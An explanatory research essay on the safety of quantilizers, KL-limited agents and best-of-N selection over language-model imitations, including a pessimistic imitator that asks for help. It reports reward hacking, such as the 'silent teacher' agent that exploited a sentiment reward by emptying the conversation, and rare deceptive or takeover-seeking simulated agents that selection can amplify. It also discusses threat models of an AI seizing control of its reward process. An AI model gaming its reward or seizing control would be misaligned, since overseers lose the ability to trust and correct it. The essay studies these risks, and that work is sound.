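Training on prediction pushes a base model to spread its probability widely, because the loss penalizes leaving out human actions far more than adding inhuman ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that reward training usually uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction from prediction training, which penalizes the model only on outputs it gives probability to. The model can then concentrate on one good output and ignore the others.

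Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the result. Write b(a) for the base model's probability of output a and r(a) for the reward. The number β is larger when training does less to hold the model near its base version. The ideal tuned model then gives each output a probability proportional to

b(a)·exp(β·r(a))

Suppose two outputs start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.1 higher. At β = 10, the higher-reward output gets 73% of their combined probability, and at β = 100 it gets 99.995%. A small preference among raters can therefore make the model almost always produce one output rather than the other.

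*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) points out that a model rewarded only for correct answers, with no penalty for moving away from the base model, can earn the maximum reward by giving one correct answer every time. Spreading its probability over all the correct answers would earn the same reward, so the reward does nothing to preserve variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a weak penalty may not be enough either, because a real network can't reach the ideal distribution exactly, and among the distributions it can reach, a weak penalty makes staying close to the base model count for less than a slightly higher success rate.

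Dierking and colleagues tested the narrowing directly by training models from three families, including GPT-4.1 mini, on everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma had two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism and collectivism. The researchers trained the models to prefer one side. Models that were shown the preferred answers soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including questions on topics they had not trained on. Reward training and a related method had the same effect.

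As training went on, the models also became worse at taking the other side when prompted to. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which answer matched the side in the prompt. Further training on identifying the matching answers restored much of this ability and changed the models' own preferences little. A designer who prompts a tuned model to answer as a particular trusted person depends on this ability, because a model without it will present its own preferred answer as that person's.

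### What collapse does to the cost bound

If a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, the share of people who would give that answer limits the probability ratio, as it did for the survey copies. The ratio is at most 2.5 if 40% of people would give that answer, and at most 50 if 2% would.

When the collapse is complete, a quantilizer takes the favored action every time, whatever q is. That action contributes p(a)·c(a) to the human expected cost, so its cost can't exceed the human expected cost divided by p(a), the probability that a human takes it. The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 2.5 times the human one in the first case and 50 times in the second, compared with a limit of 100 times for a 1% quantilizer with a perfect imitation. The collapsed quantilizer gains nothing from selection, but it is relatively safe as long as people take the favored action fairly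 often.

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 repeatedly named Valparaíso, Chile, when asked for a random city. If one person in 1,000 would say Valparaíso and the model always does, the model says it 1,000 times as often as people do. That is harmless for a city, but a model that always took an equally rare action could do up to 1,000 times as much harm as humans do on average. Dierking and colleagues' dilemmas were much less risky in this respect, because both answers were reasonable. If 55% of people prefer an answer, a model can choose it at most about 1.8 times as often as people do.

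A partial collapse can be much safer or much more dangerous than a complete one, depending on where the model puts its remaining probability. Suppose that a model gives 95% of its probability to one dull, harmless action, and that a 1% quantilizer selects only from the other 5% because it finds better actions there. If that 5% follows the human distribution, the quantilizer picks from the top fifth of human behavior, and its expected harm is at most five times the human level. But if a fifth of that 5% is inhuman and scores highest, the quantilizer takes only inhuman actions. Someone reading a few samples would probably not notice the difference, because 95% of the model's output is the same in both cases.

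### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Developers often avoid a model's unreliable tail by sampling only from the more likely tokens. One rule keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens at each step. Another keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 95%, and a third drops any token that is much less likely than the most likely one. Each rule then scales up the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

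If the inhuman part of a model's output is spread over thousands of strange tokens, each very unlikely, a cutoff can remove nearly all of it. For the model that behaves like a human 99% of the time, a cutoff would remove most of the inhuman 1% if it were spread out this way. The cutoff may also remove rare, harmful things that people do. Both effects make the quantilizer safer.

The trouble is that a cutoff looks only at how likely a token is. Here is one step of a task, with invented numbers and a rule that drops everything below 1%:

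| Next step | People | Imitation | Imitation after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as usual | 98% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| Stop and check with a supervisor | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Use a clever, honest shortcut | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Start a fluent but inhuman plan | 0% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Issue a garbled command | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |

The cutoff removes the garbled commands, but it also removes the check and the shortcut. It does not remove the inhuman plan. If the shortcut scores highest and the inhuman plan second, a 1% quantilizer uses the shortcut 20% of the time before the cutoff and never after it.

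Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that real models mix good and bad tokens in much this way. They took possible next tokens in a task, let the model complete the text from each one, and had another model judge whether the result made sense. In a story written by Qwen3.5-35B, sensible and senseless continuations alternated far down the ranking. A strict cutoff excluded many sensible continuations, and a loose cutoff included many senseless ones. Larger models were only slightly better.

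The losses accumulate over a long text. If a cutoff strict enough to exclude nonsense keeps 90% of the sensible continuations at each of 50 steps, the model can still generate only about 0.5% of the sensible texts. This is a particular problem for a quantilizer, because the outstanding plans it is meant to find may be among the unusual texts the cutoff removes.

Raising the temperature brings back some rare options but also produces more nonsense. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites evidence that a higher temperature can't recover the variety that training removed.

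The ranking was sometimes correct. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked a model to name a random US state, it ranked the valid names above everything else, so a cutoff in the right place would have kept all of them and excluded everything else. Their tests measured whether text made sense, not whether people would write it, and sensible text can describe a plan that no human would make.

Cutoffs also make every surviving text more likely, because they scale up the probabilities of the remaining tokens. A cutoff that keeps at least 95% of the probability at each step multiplies each remaining token's probability by at most 1.053, but over 100 tokens this can compound to a factor of about 169. A harmful plan made of ordinary words could therefore gain more probability from the cutoff than from a 1% quantilizer's selection, which multiplies it by at most 100.

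Banayeeanzade and colleagues suggest giving the sampling method a separate signal of which tokens are valid. Such a signal could remove the garbled commands in the table and keep the supervisor check and the shortcut. It would also keep the inhuman plan, because that plan is fluent.

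## A language model trained for reward that learned to say nothing

If the imitation gives enough probability to a fluent plan that no human would make, a sampling cutoff can't remove it. Better training may not solve this. Cohen and colleagues argue that in a new situation even an ideal imitator must allow for behavior that the people it imitates would never show, especially if that behavior is simple. An agent that seeks reward can then make the behavior common. Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealized imitator and report an experiment in which a language model learned to stay silent.

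### Why an ideal imitator can't rule out inhuman behavior

The theorem concerns a Bayesian imitator, which starts with a list of rules that people's behavior might follow and gives each a weight. As it observes people, it shifts weight toward the rules that predicted them best. Its own prediction is the weighted average of theirs. Cohen and colleagues use an extreme version, Solomonoff induction, in which the list contains every prediction rule that a computer program can express. Each extra bit of a program's length halves its starting weight.

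Take any program on the list. Someone could write a variant that makes the same predictions until a particular event happens for the first time, and from then on predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward. The variant is longer than the original by at most

Δ = K(reward) + K(event) + K(target) + d bits

Here K is the length of the shortest program that specifies something. The target is a number that determines when the search for high-reward actions stops, and d is the fixed length of the search code.

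The variant therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. The two make identical predictions until the event happens, so observing people before then can't favor either one. Because every program on the list has such a variant, the variants together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight when the event happens, and the imitator gives the reward-seeking behavior at least that much probability. An agent can copy the imitator until the event, which adds no KL divergence, and then switch to this behavior, which adds at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats.

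Δ doesn't depend on how the trusted people behaved, so the result is the same for careful and reckless people. The amount of training data doesn't appear in it either. More data matters only because more events have already happened and can't serve as the trigger, so the simplest event still to come takes longer to describe. But that length grows extremely slowly, because the passing of time alone supplies new events. For example, an imitator with three million steps of data hasn't reached step ten million, and one with 50 million steps hasn't reached step one billion, and both of those later steps are easy to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

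The theorem is alarming only if nearly maximal reward is bad. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could permanently get the highest reward by taking control of the process that sets it, and they assume the agent is clever enough to find such a strategy.

The proof also applies to quantilizers, because it gives a minimum probability for the behavior and not just a limit on an average. If humans never seek reward in this way, the probability m(A0) that the imitation gives to actions humans never take is at least 2^−Δ, or about one in a million when Δ = 20 bits. If those actions score highest, a 1% quantilizer takes them in at least about one in 10,000 decisions.

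But Δ is probably much larger than 20. Cohen and colleagues call d small, but it has to cover a search procedure and Bayes' rule, which would take far more than 100 bits in an ordinary programming language. Even at 100 bits, the length of about 12 characters of text, the guaranteed probability is below one in 10^30. At that probability, a 1% quantilizer would practically never select the behavior. The theorem by itself is no evidence that a 1% quantilizer is dangerous, but it does show that more data from more careful people would not reduce the probability to zero.

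Solomonoff induction is also impossible to compute, which Cohen and colleagues name as the main limitation of their negative results. But they see Solomonoff induction as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and warn that real systems could have the same problem as they become more careful. A real language model has already learned about goals and plans from text, so it might give reward-seeking behavior much more probability than the theorem guarantees.

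An agent can use such a probability while diverging little from the imitation. In the earlier two-action example, the person never takes one of the actions. If the imitation takes it once in 1,000 decisions, an agent that always takes it has a divergence of only 6.9 nats from the imitation but an infinite divergence from the person.

Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would be worse. An agent allowed a distance of 0.01 can move 1% of its probability to the action with the highest reward, even if the imitation is perfect and people never take that action. A KL limit rules this out, because the divergence would be infinite.

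In an online discussion of the work by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter doubted that imitation is the weak point. The commenter argued that if an agent can work out what would earn reward in a new situation, it can probably also work out what normal behavior would be. Another replied that reward may carry over to more new situations than imitation does. People can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would not have taken some of the steps themselves. If so, a quantilizer's score could still rank actions sensibly in situations where nobody knows the human distribution.

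### The silent teacher

In their experiment, Cohen and colleagues used the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, to write the student's lines in a conversation between a teacher and a student. An agent wrote the teacher's lines by adjusting Mixtral's predictions to earn reward. After each student reply, a separate program rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

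A positive student is plausibly a sign of good teaching, but the reward has a loophole. The program rated an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5, and empty replies use very few tokens. Suppose a friendly exchange takes 32 tokens and earns 1, while a silent one takes 8 tokens and earns 0.5. Over a 256-token conversation, friendly exchanges earn 8 in total and silent ones earn 16.

Developers usually discourage drift by giving the agent a fixed penalty for its divergence at each token. Cohen and colleagues found this hard to tune, because the agent ignored a low penalty once it had found a strategy that got enough reward, and never learned much under a high one. They instead designed the agent so that it could not exceed a KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, but discarded one of the four because it learned to get far less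 reward than the others.

The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing, and the student's replies were empty too. These agents used much of their budget on the first few replies. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing it used almost none of the budget. They also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for agents to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies from the student. Those agents still used nearly all of it to move the conversation toward silence, with moderate success.

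GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and usually preferred the one with less optimization behind it:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and the 10-nat agents | Mixtral, 84.7% of the time | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral and the 20-nat agents | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| The 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agents, 82.3% | 10-nat agents, 85.7% |

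Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on conversations twice as long, with the same total budget for divergence from Mixtral. This halved the budget per token, but empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Switching to empty replies added to the divergence only once, and a longer conversation left more time after the switch. The researchers conclude that developers should think about the total divergence, not the divergence per token.

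The silence may have been an imitation error. An agent with a 10-nat budget can always be silent only if Mixtral is silent in at least one conversation in e^10, or about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with nothing in even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data. If they are right, Mixtral gave silence far more probability than people do. But they did not count such conversations, and text from the web may include blank worksheets and damaged transcripts. The reward was also at fault, because the agents would not have been led toward silence if empty replies had earned nothing, however much probability Mixtral gave them.

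The experiment confirms only part of the argument. Silence is simple and earned a lot of reward, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that its simplicity did not come from its being the best strategy, so they did not test the claim that nearly optimal behavior tends to be simple. They call the result bad but not catastrophic, and say the model and the training were both too weak to show the failure the theorem describes. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when uncertain.

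### Converting a KL budget to q

Because a quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action above the cut by 1/q, its KL divergence from its base distribution is ln(1/q), or slightly less if the cut falls in the middle of an action. For best-of-N sampling, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the divergence is at most ln N − (N−1)/N. This makes it possible to compare the methods:

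| Method | KL divergence from the base distribution | Largest factor by which it can raise a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer with q = 10% | 2.3 nats | 10 |
| Best of 75 | At most 3.3 | 75 |
| Best of 256 | At most 4.5 | 256 |
| Quantilizer with q = 1% | 4.6 | 100 |
| Best of 512 | At most 5.2 | 512 |
| Quantilizer with q = 1/22,026 | 10 | 22,026 |
| Agent with a budget of 10 nats | At most 10 | No fixed limit |
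| Agent with a budget of 20 nats | At most 20 | No fixed limit |

By this measure, a budget of 10 nats matches a q of about 1 in 22,000, and a budget of 20 nats matches about 1 in 485 million. Both are far more selective than q = 1%.

The match is loose because a KL budget limits only the average logarithm of the change in probability. Suppose a disaster has a probability of one in a million in the base distribution and scores above everything else. A 1% quantilizer causes it once in 10,000 decisions. An agent with a KL budget of 4.6 nats, which equals the quantilizer's divergence, could cause it 38% of the time. That is a 380,000-fold increase, but its logarithm is only about 12.9, and it counts toward the average only in the 38% of cases where the agent causes the disaster. With 10 nats, the agent could cause the disaster 76% of the time, compared with 2.2% for a quantilizer with the same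 divergence.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this weakness can defeat a KL penalty. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not rare enough, some agents can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. They can do this by giving a little probability to outputs whose rewards are hugely overestimated. A quantilizer uses only the ranking of actions, so it gains nothing from an enormous score, though errors can still decide which actions rank highest. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light-tailed errors, in which case loosening the KL penalty can make an optimal agent arbitrarily useful.

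The silent teacher is therefore less worrying than it looks for a quantilizer that chooses whole conversations. If Mixtral were silent throughout one conversation in 22,000, a 1% quantilizer would be silent throughout at most one in 220. The true rate is probably lower, since the 10-nat agents could not reliably stay silent. But a quantilizer that chose each reply separately at q = 1% would add as much as 4.6 nats of divergence per reply. By the fifth reply, the total could exceed the 20 nats at which the teacher fell silent.

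Some developers have since loosened the KL limit or dropped it. Cohen and colleagues wrote that all of the most advanced language models were trained under such a limit, but *DAPO* (2025), a method for training models to reason, omits it on the grounds that these models have to move far from their starting point. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps a penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, so the penalty no longer limits the total drift. The equivalent for a quantilizer would be to use its output distribution as the next base distribution. If the score stays the same, three rounds at q = 10% are equivalent to one round at q = 0.1%.

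### Experiments with milder selection

Studies of best-of-N sampling test selection much closer to q = 1%. They show that selection this strong can do harm, but mainly because the scores are faulty.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, write up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model chose one. On grade-school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to unusual answers, on which the reward model is unreliable. With more answers to choose from, the reward model is more likely to find an unusual one that it overrates.

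To fix this, they trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. Its predictions are worse for unusual answers, so they subtracted its prediction error from the reward. Final accuracy rose to 81.1% on the math problems and 11.0% on the reasoning tasks. Choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward scored higher on the reasoning tasks, at 22.1%.

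A quantilizer's designer could use this penalty, and it might remove some strange actions. But the network learned what is typical from the language model's own answers, so it would accept inhuman behavior that the model often produces, and it might reject an excellent human solution that the model rarely produces.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, added a safety filter. They used the open model Qwen2.5 7B to generate 256 answers to each of 714 prompts, most of which were attempts to get harmful content. One model filtered out answers it classified as unsafe, and a reward model picked the best of the rest. A separate classifier then checked whether the chosen answer was unsafe.

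The share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256 with the Beaver reward model, but fell to 6.8% with another, Skywork. Both runs used the same candidate answers and filter, so only the ranking can explain the difference. Even with Beaver, the share grew by a factor of about 1.5, although nothing in the method would have prevented it from reaching 100%.

Wachi and colleagues also show how bad the result could be in theory. If 1% of the model's answers are unsafe but pass the filter, and they outscore every safe answer, best-of-N returns an unsafe one at least 63% of the time at N = 100 and 99% of the time at N = 500. They distinguish *contamination*, the unsafe answers that get past the filter, from *amplification*, the extra probability that selection gives them. One can limit amplification by limiting how far the final choices concentrate on a few answers. If κ is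 the unsafe share before selection, the unsafe share afterwards is at most

κ + √((C − 1)·κ·(1 − κ))

where C is the average ratio of an answer's final probability to its earlier one, with the average taken over the final choices. For a quantilizer, C is at most 1/q.

At C = 100, an unsafe probability of one in a million can rise to at most about 1%. This limit is much tighter than the 38% allowed by a KL budget of 4.6 nats, but looser than the quantilizer's 0.01%. All three calculations start from the unsafe share in the model's output, not in human behavior. If imitation errors have already raised that share to one in 1,000, the limit at C = 100 is about 32%, and the quantilizer's is 10%. Wachi and colleagues likewise note that limiting amplification cannot remove contamination already in the model.

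Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested a simulated robot arm with and without errors in the score. A model turned camera images and written instructions into movements of the arm. The 60 tasks included placing objects while avoiding simulated human hands. The model proposed up to 75 short movements at a time, and a simulator predicted the result of each one and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers compared an accurate simulator with three faulty ones, which misjudged either where objects were or how strongly the arm responded to commands. The errors affected only the scoring.

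| Selection | Task completed safely | Safety rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| None (N = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, accurate scoring | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Best of 75, faulty scoring | 47.0% | 9.1% |

On average, then, even faulty selection was slightly better than none, but some tasks went much worse. When the robot had to place a banana, raising N from 5 to 50 increased the share of attempts that broke a safety rule from 40% to 80%. But that result comes from ten attempts at each setting, and Khattar and colleagues chose such tasks to illustrate the problem.

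They also tried rejecting every movement that the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe. In one comparison, the number of decisions that were still unsafe rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75, because a larger set of candidates contained more unsafe movements that looked safe and scored well. Choosing at random with a preference for high scores, rather than always taking the top one, helped somewhat. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, this method raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and lowered violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. This somewhat supports the quantilizer's random choice, though no single setting worked best for every kind of error.

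Selection here was also stronger than N = 75 suggests. The robot chose again after every five steps, so a 200-step attempt involved 40 choices. Each choice could add up to 3.3 nats of divergence, for a total of about 133 nats, far more than the silent teacher's budget. The average result still improved, which is evidence that a large divergence doesn't always lead to disaster. The outcome also depends on what the score rewards and what the model proposes.

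None of these experiments measures the effect of faulty imitation. They keep the model that proposes actions fixed and vary the number of samples or the scoring, and none compares the model's proposals with what people would do. Some of the 9.1% of unsafe answers from Qwen may be things people would also write, and others may be imitation errors. A direct test would apply the same score and q to human and imitated actions, then compare the harm.

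### Stronger selection and simulated non-human agents

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives a reason to expect imitation errors to matter more as selection gets stronger. A single sample from a model prompted to act as a good person is about as safe as that person and no more capable. Prompting for an extremely capable person gives better but riskier answers, such as a biologist's useful invention that also makes engineered pandemics more likely. Drawing many samples and keeping the best gives the answer of an even more capable biologist who is unlikely to exist, or of the same biologist on the best day of their life.

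The simulated agents discussed so far are human. But the rarest samples may include the deceptive AI that the post warns about, and its answers could score very well. The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

Whether selection favors the non-human agents depends on how often their answers get extremely high scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyzes a similar competition between correct and incorrect answers, in which the upper tails of their scores determine whether more samples help or hurt. Incorrect answers can be selected if their scores vary enough.

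The same reasoning applies to human and inhuman actions. Suppose that 1% of an imitation's actions are inhuman, and that their scores have the same average as those of human actions but twice the standard deviation. If both follow normal curves, the inhuman share grows as q falls:

| q | Share of the quantilizer's actions that are inhuman |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 10% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
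| 0.01% | 98% |

If the scores of inhuman actions varied less than those of human actions, stronger selection would remove the inhuman actions instead. This is probably true of garbled commands, which nearly always fail. The scores of a simulated AI that is much better than people at some tasks and useless at others would vary widely, as in the table.

One commenter on the post objects that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that optimize without a generative model, when the base distribution is safe and the task needs little selection. They were never meant to make generative models themselves safer. The commenter also considers the statistical trade-off less important than the possibility that the base distribution is unsafe.

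Another reply suggests improving the model gradually by training it on its own outputs and always asking for work that is only fairly good by the current standard. The post's author agrees that this might avoid a sudden switch to simulating a non-human agent, but does not find it very comforting, because small steps could still lead from an ordinary person to a dangerous AI. Each round would also train the model on its own errors.

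### The case that imitation alone is safe

Cohen has also defended imitation. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people with such control would let everyone die. A system that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of any person, and training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from people.

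Cohen and Hutter respond to six arguments for the opposite view. One, which they attribute to David Krueger, resembles the theorem about the Bayesian imitator. The best possible way to do a task is often simpler to describe than the way a human would do it, so an imitator might infer that the people it observed were optimizing, and then optimize far beyond what they did. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator's explanation has to fit all of its data, and that a rule by which people act like people in most situations but like perfect optimizers in a few special ones would be oddly complicated.

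Yet the theorem's proof relies on such a rule, a program that imitates people until a new event occurs and then seeks reward. The two arguments are compatible because a cumbersome rule gets a small but nonzero probability. If that probability is one in a million, a system that only imitates people would follow the rule once in a million such situations. A 1% quantilizer could follow it once in 10,000, and an agent with a KL budget of 10 nats could follow it most of the time.

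Another of the six arguments, which Cohen and Hutter attribute to the writer Gwern Branwen, bears on the simulated deceptive AI. An imitator might treat its own output as the story of an AI that takes over the world, and continue the story. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world. The actions that succeed in the author's story would fail in reality, so a faithful imitation of the author would be harmless.

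This answer is weaker if the imitation has learned more than people know, because its stories might sometimes contain a plan that works. If the quantilizer's score depends on whether a plan would succeed in reality, selection would favor working plans over merely fictional ones.

The main argument also relies on human history, which shows what people have done with the power they had but provides no evidence of what they would do if they could control everyone else. Some might take the opportunity. An imitation with ordinary human abilities would face the same obstacles as people, but one with much greater abilities might not, even if it copied human motives perfectly.

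Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with long-term planners trained to be as competent as possible, which they consider a serious extinction risk, and recommend that regulators treat the two differently. A quantilizer can fall anywhere between them. At q = 100% it only imitates, so their argument about imitators applies in full. As q falls, rare behavior becomes more likely and the argument weakens.

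## An imitator that leaves actions out and asks for help

To remedy failures like the silent teacher, Cohen and colleagues point to an imitator that deliberately errs in one direction. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes this imitator, which is designed to give each action no more than the probability that the human would take it. It assigns the remaining probability to asking the person what to do.

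### Taking the lowest plausible probability

Like the ordinary Bayesian imitator, this one weights models of the person by how well they predict. It goes through the models from most to least likely and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those before it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns, instead of averaging the models.

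Here is an invented example with three models of a trader:

| Action | Model A (weight 50%) | Model B (30%) | Model C (20%) | Weighted average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy an index fund | 60% | 55% | 50% | 56.5% | 50% |
| Leave the money in the bank | 30% | 25% | 40% | 30.5% | 25% |
| Back one well-researched company | 9% | 5% | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| Flood the exchange with fake orders | 1% | 15% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

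Suppose model C is true, so the trader never places fake orders. The average of the models gives fake orders a 5% probability, and if they score highest, a 1% quantilizer places them every time. The pessimistic imitator gives them zero probability. Its probabilities add up to 80%, and it asks the trader for help in the other 20% of decisions.

If the imitator keeps the true model, the lowest probability that any kept model gives an action can't be higher than the true one, p(a). No probability ratio in the earlier cost bound then exceeds 1, and actions that humans never take get zero probability. But this depends on α. Any value up to 20% keeps all three models here. At 25%, the imitator would drop model C, the lowest probability for fake orders would be 1%, and a 1% quantilizer would place them whenever it acted without asking for help.

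Let w be the true model's initial weight. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator keeps the true model forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. Setting α to a thousandth of w therefore gives 99.9% confidence over the system's whole lifetime, and a quantilizer's selection doesn't multiply the remaining 0.1% chance that the imitator drops the true model. However, the true model has to be on the list, and the designer has to estimate w. The researchers have no general method for doing so.

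### How often it asks

Each answer from the person shifts weight toward the models that predicted it, so the models that remain plausible tend to agree more and the imitator asks less often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if you cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the cubes over all time, the expected total is finite. Requests become rare but may never stop. For example, an imitator that asks with probability 1/√t at step t meets this condition. It makes about 2,000 requests in its first million steps, and by then it asks about once every 1,000 steps.

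The proven limit on that total is very loose:

(number of actions)/α³ × (24/w + 12)

The researchers also simulated a travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients. For each request, the agent says yes or no to four features, such as a Michelin star, and says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 that depends on the client and the feature. That makes 531,441 possible models of the agent. A client quits once the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client quit. Clients wanted a recommendation in about 12,000 steps per run, so the imitator handled about 96% of requests alone. If all the models started with equal weight, the formula gives a limit of about 10^50. The test was easy because the true model was among the possible ones and the same three clients kept coming back.

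### Where the missing probability goes

Write l(a) for the lowest probability that any kept model gives action a, and Z for the sum of these over all actions. Suppose that the agent asks for help with probability 1 − Z and otherwise quantilizes. When it quantilizes, its base distribution is l(a)/Z, so selection can raise an action to at most l(a)/(qZ). It quantilizes in only a share Z of decisions, and the two Zs cancel:

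Probability that the agent itself takes a ≤ Z·l(a)/(qZ) = l(a)/q ≤ p(a)/q

This is Taylor's original bound for the true human distribution, even though the designer never had to know that distribution. The person's answers add at most (1 − Z)·p(a), so at q = 1% the total is at most 101 times the human probability instead of 100.

An agent that rescales the retained probabilities to add up to one, and never asks, has a looser bound of p(a)/(qZ). Suppose that people cause a disaster once in a million decisions and that q = 1%:

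| Z | Decisions handed to the person | Bound on the agent causing the disaster if it asks | Bound if it rescales and never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

If the imitator uses the probability it leaves out to ask the person for help, the bound still holds. If it spreads that probability over the remaining actions instead, the bound can become 100 times weaker. The worst case arises when the models assign the same probability to the harmful action but different probabilities to harmless ones. For example, if every model assigns the disaster a probability of one in a million but they differ on how the person would word an email, the imitator keeps the full probability of disaster and leaves out most of the probability of the emails.

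If the agent can't ask for help often, its designer can weaken the selection instead. Keeping the top q/Z of the rescaled distribution restores the bound of p(a)/q without any requests. With q = 1% and Z = 0.5, the agent keeps the top 2%. With Z = 0.01 it keeps everything, so it no longer selects at all, and for any smaller Z it has to ask for help to maintain the bound.

Cohen and colleagues reach a similar result for agents with a KL budget. Lowering the base probabilities can only increase the divergence, so an agent that stays within its budget relative to the pessimistic imitator also stays within it relative to the real person. They let the agent decline to act because there may be no set of action probabilities that sums to 1 and fits the budget. Rescaling the imitator's probabilities to sum to 1 uses ln(1/Z) nats of the budget, where Z is their sum before rescaling. This is 0.69 nats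 at Z = 0.5 and 4.6 at Z = 0.01.

### What the caution costs

Nobody can run this imitator on a realistic list of models. Cohen and colleagues call it intractable and describe approximating it as an open question, so they have no experiments on using it to restrain an agent.

The imitator would also often ask for help during long outputs. If the models agree on 90% of the probability at each token, it has about a one in 38,000 chance of writing 100 tokens without asking. At 99% agreement, the chance is 37%.

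The imitator drops a useful rare action whenever a single plausible model rules it out. This can move a harmful action into the quantilizer's top fraction, as in the example of the honest solution and the exploit, though the harmful action's probability never exceeds p(a)/q. Asking for help doesn't make up for the loss, because a person who finds the excellent solution 0.9% of the time finds it no more often when asked. Cohen and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman" performance at best.

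The number of requests may be the biggest obstacle. Cohen presented the work in an online post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, where the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a hard case. Suppose there are N models, one of them right, and N decisions that look alike. On one decision, every wrong model outputs the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, only one wrong model outputs something other than the correct action. The imitator can't tell which decision is dangerous, so it has to ask for help on all of them. The number of requests grows in proportion to 1/w, and Christiano thought that w for a model of a human could be less than one in 2 to the power of 100 trillion.

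Cohen accepted the worst case but found it unrealistic, because most wrong models would mispredict something ordinary early on, such as the wording of a paragraph. A few observations would eliminate huge numbers of them. After that, the outcome would depend on the true model's weight relative to models that behave well until a chosen moment.

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy sketched a way for the agent to ask for help less often. It assumes that the person is predictable, that there are two possible actions, and that the treacherous models have a combined starting weight of at most ε. The agent then needs to ask only when the weights behind the two actions differ by ε or less, which takes roughly log(1/ε) + ε/w requests. If ε is one in 1,000 and w is one in 100,000, that is about 110 requests, whereas 1/w would be 100,000. Christiano agreed that this settled the question for predictable people,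 but thought that ε/w could well be 2^100 or more.

Other researchers have replaced the list of models with a measure of how similar two situations are. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that in general an agent must either ask for help constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. They also prove that the rate of requests and the agent's extra risk both fall to zero over time if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn and advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one.

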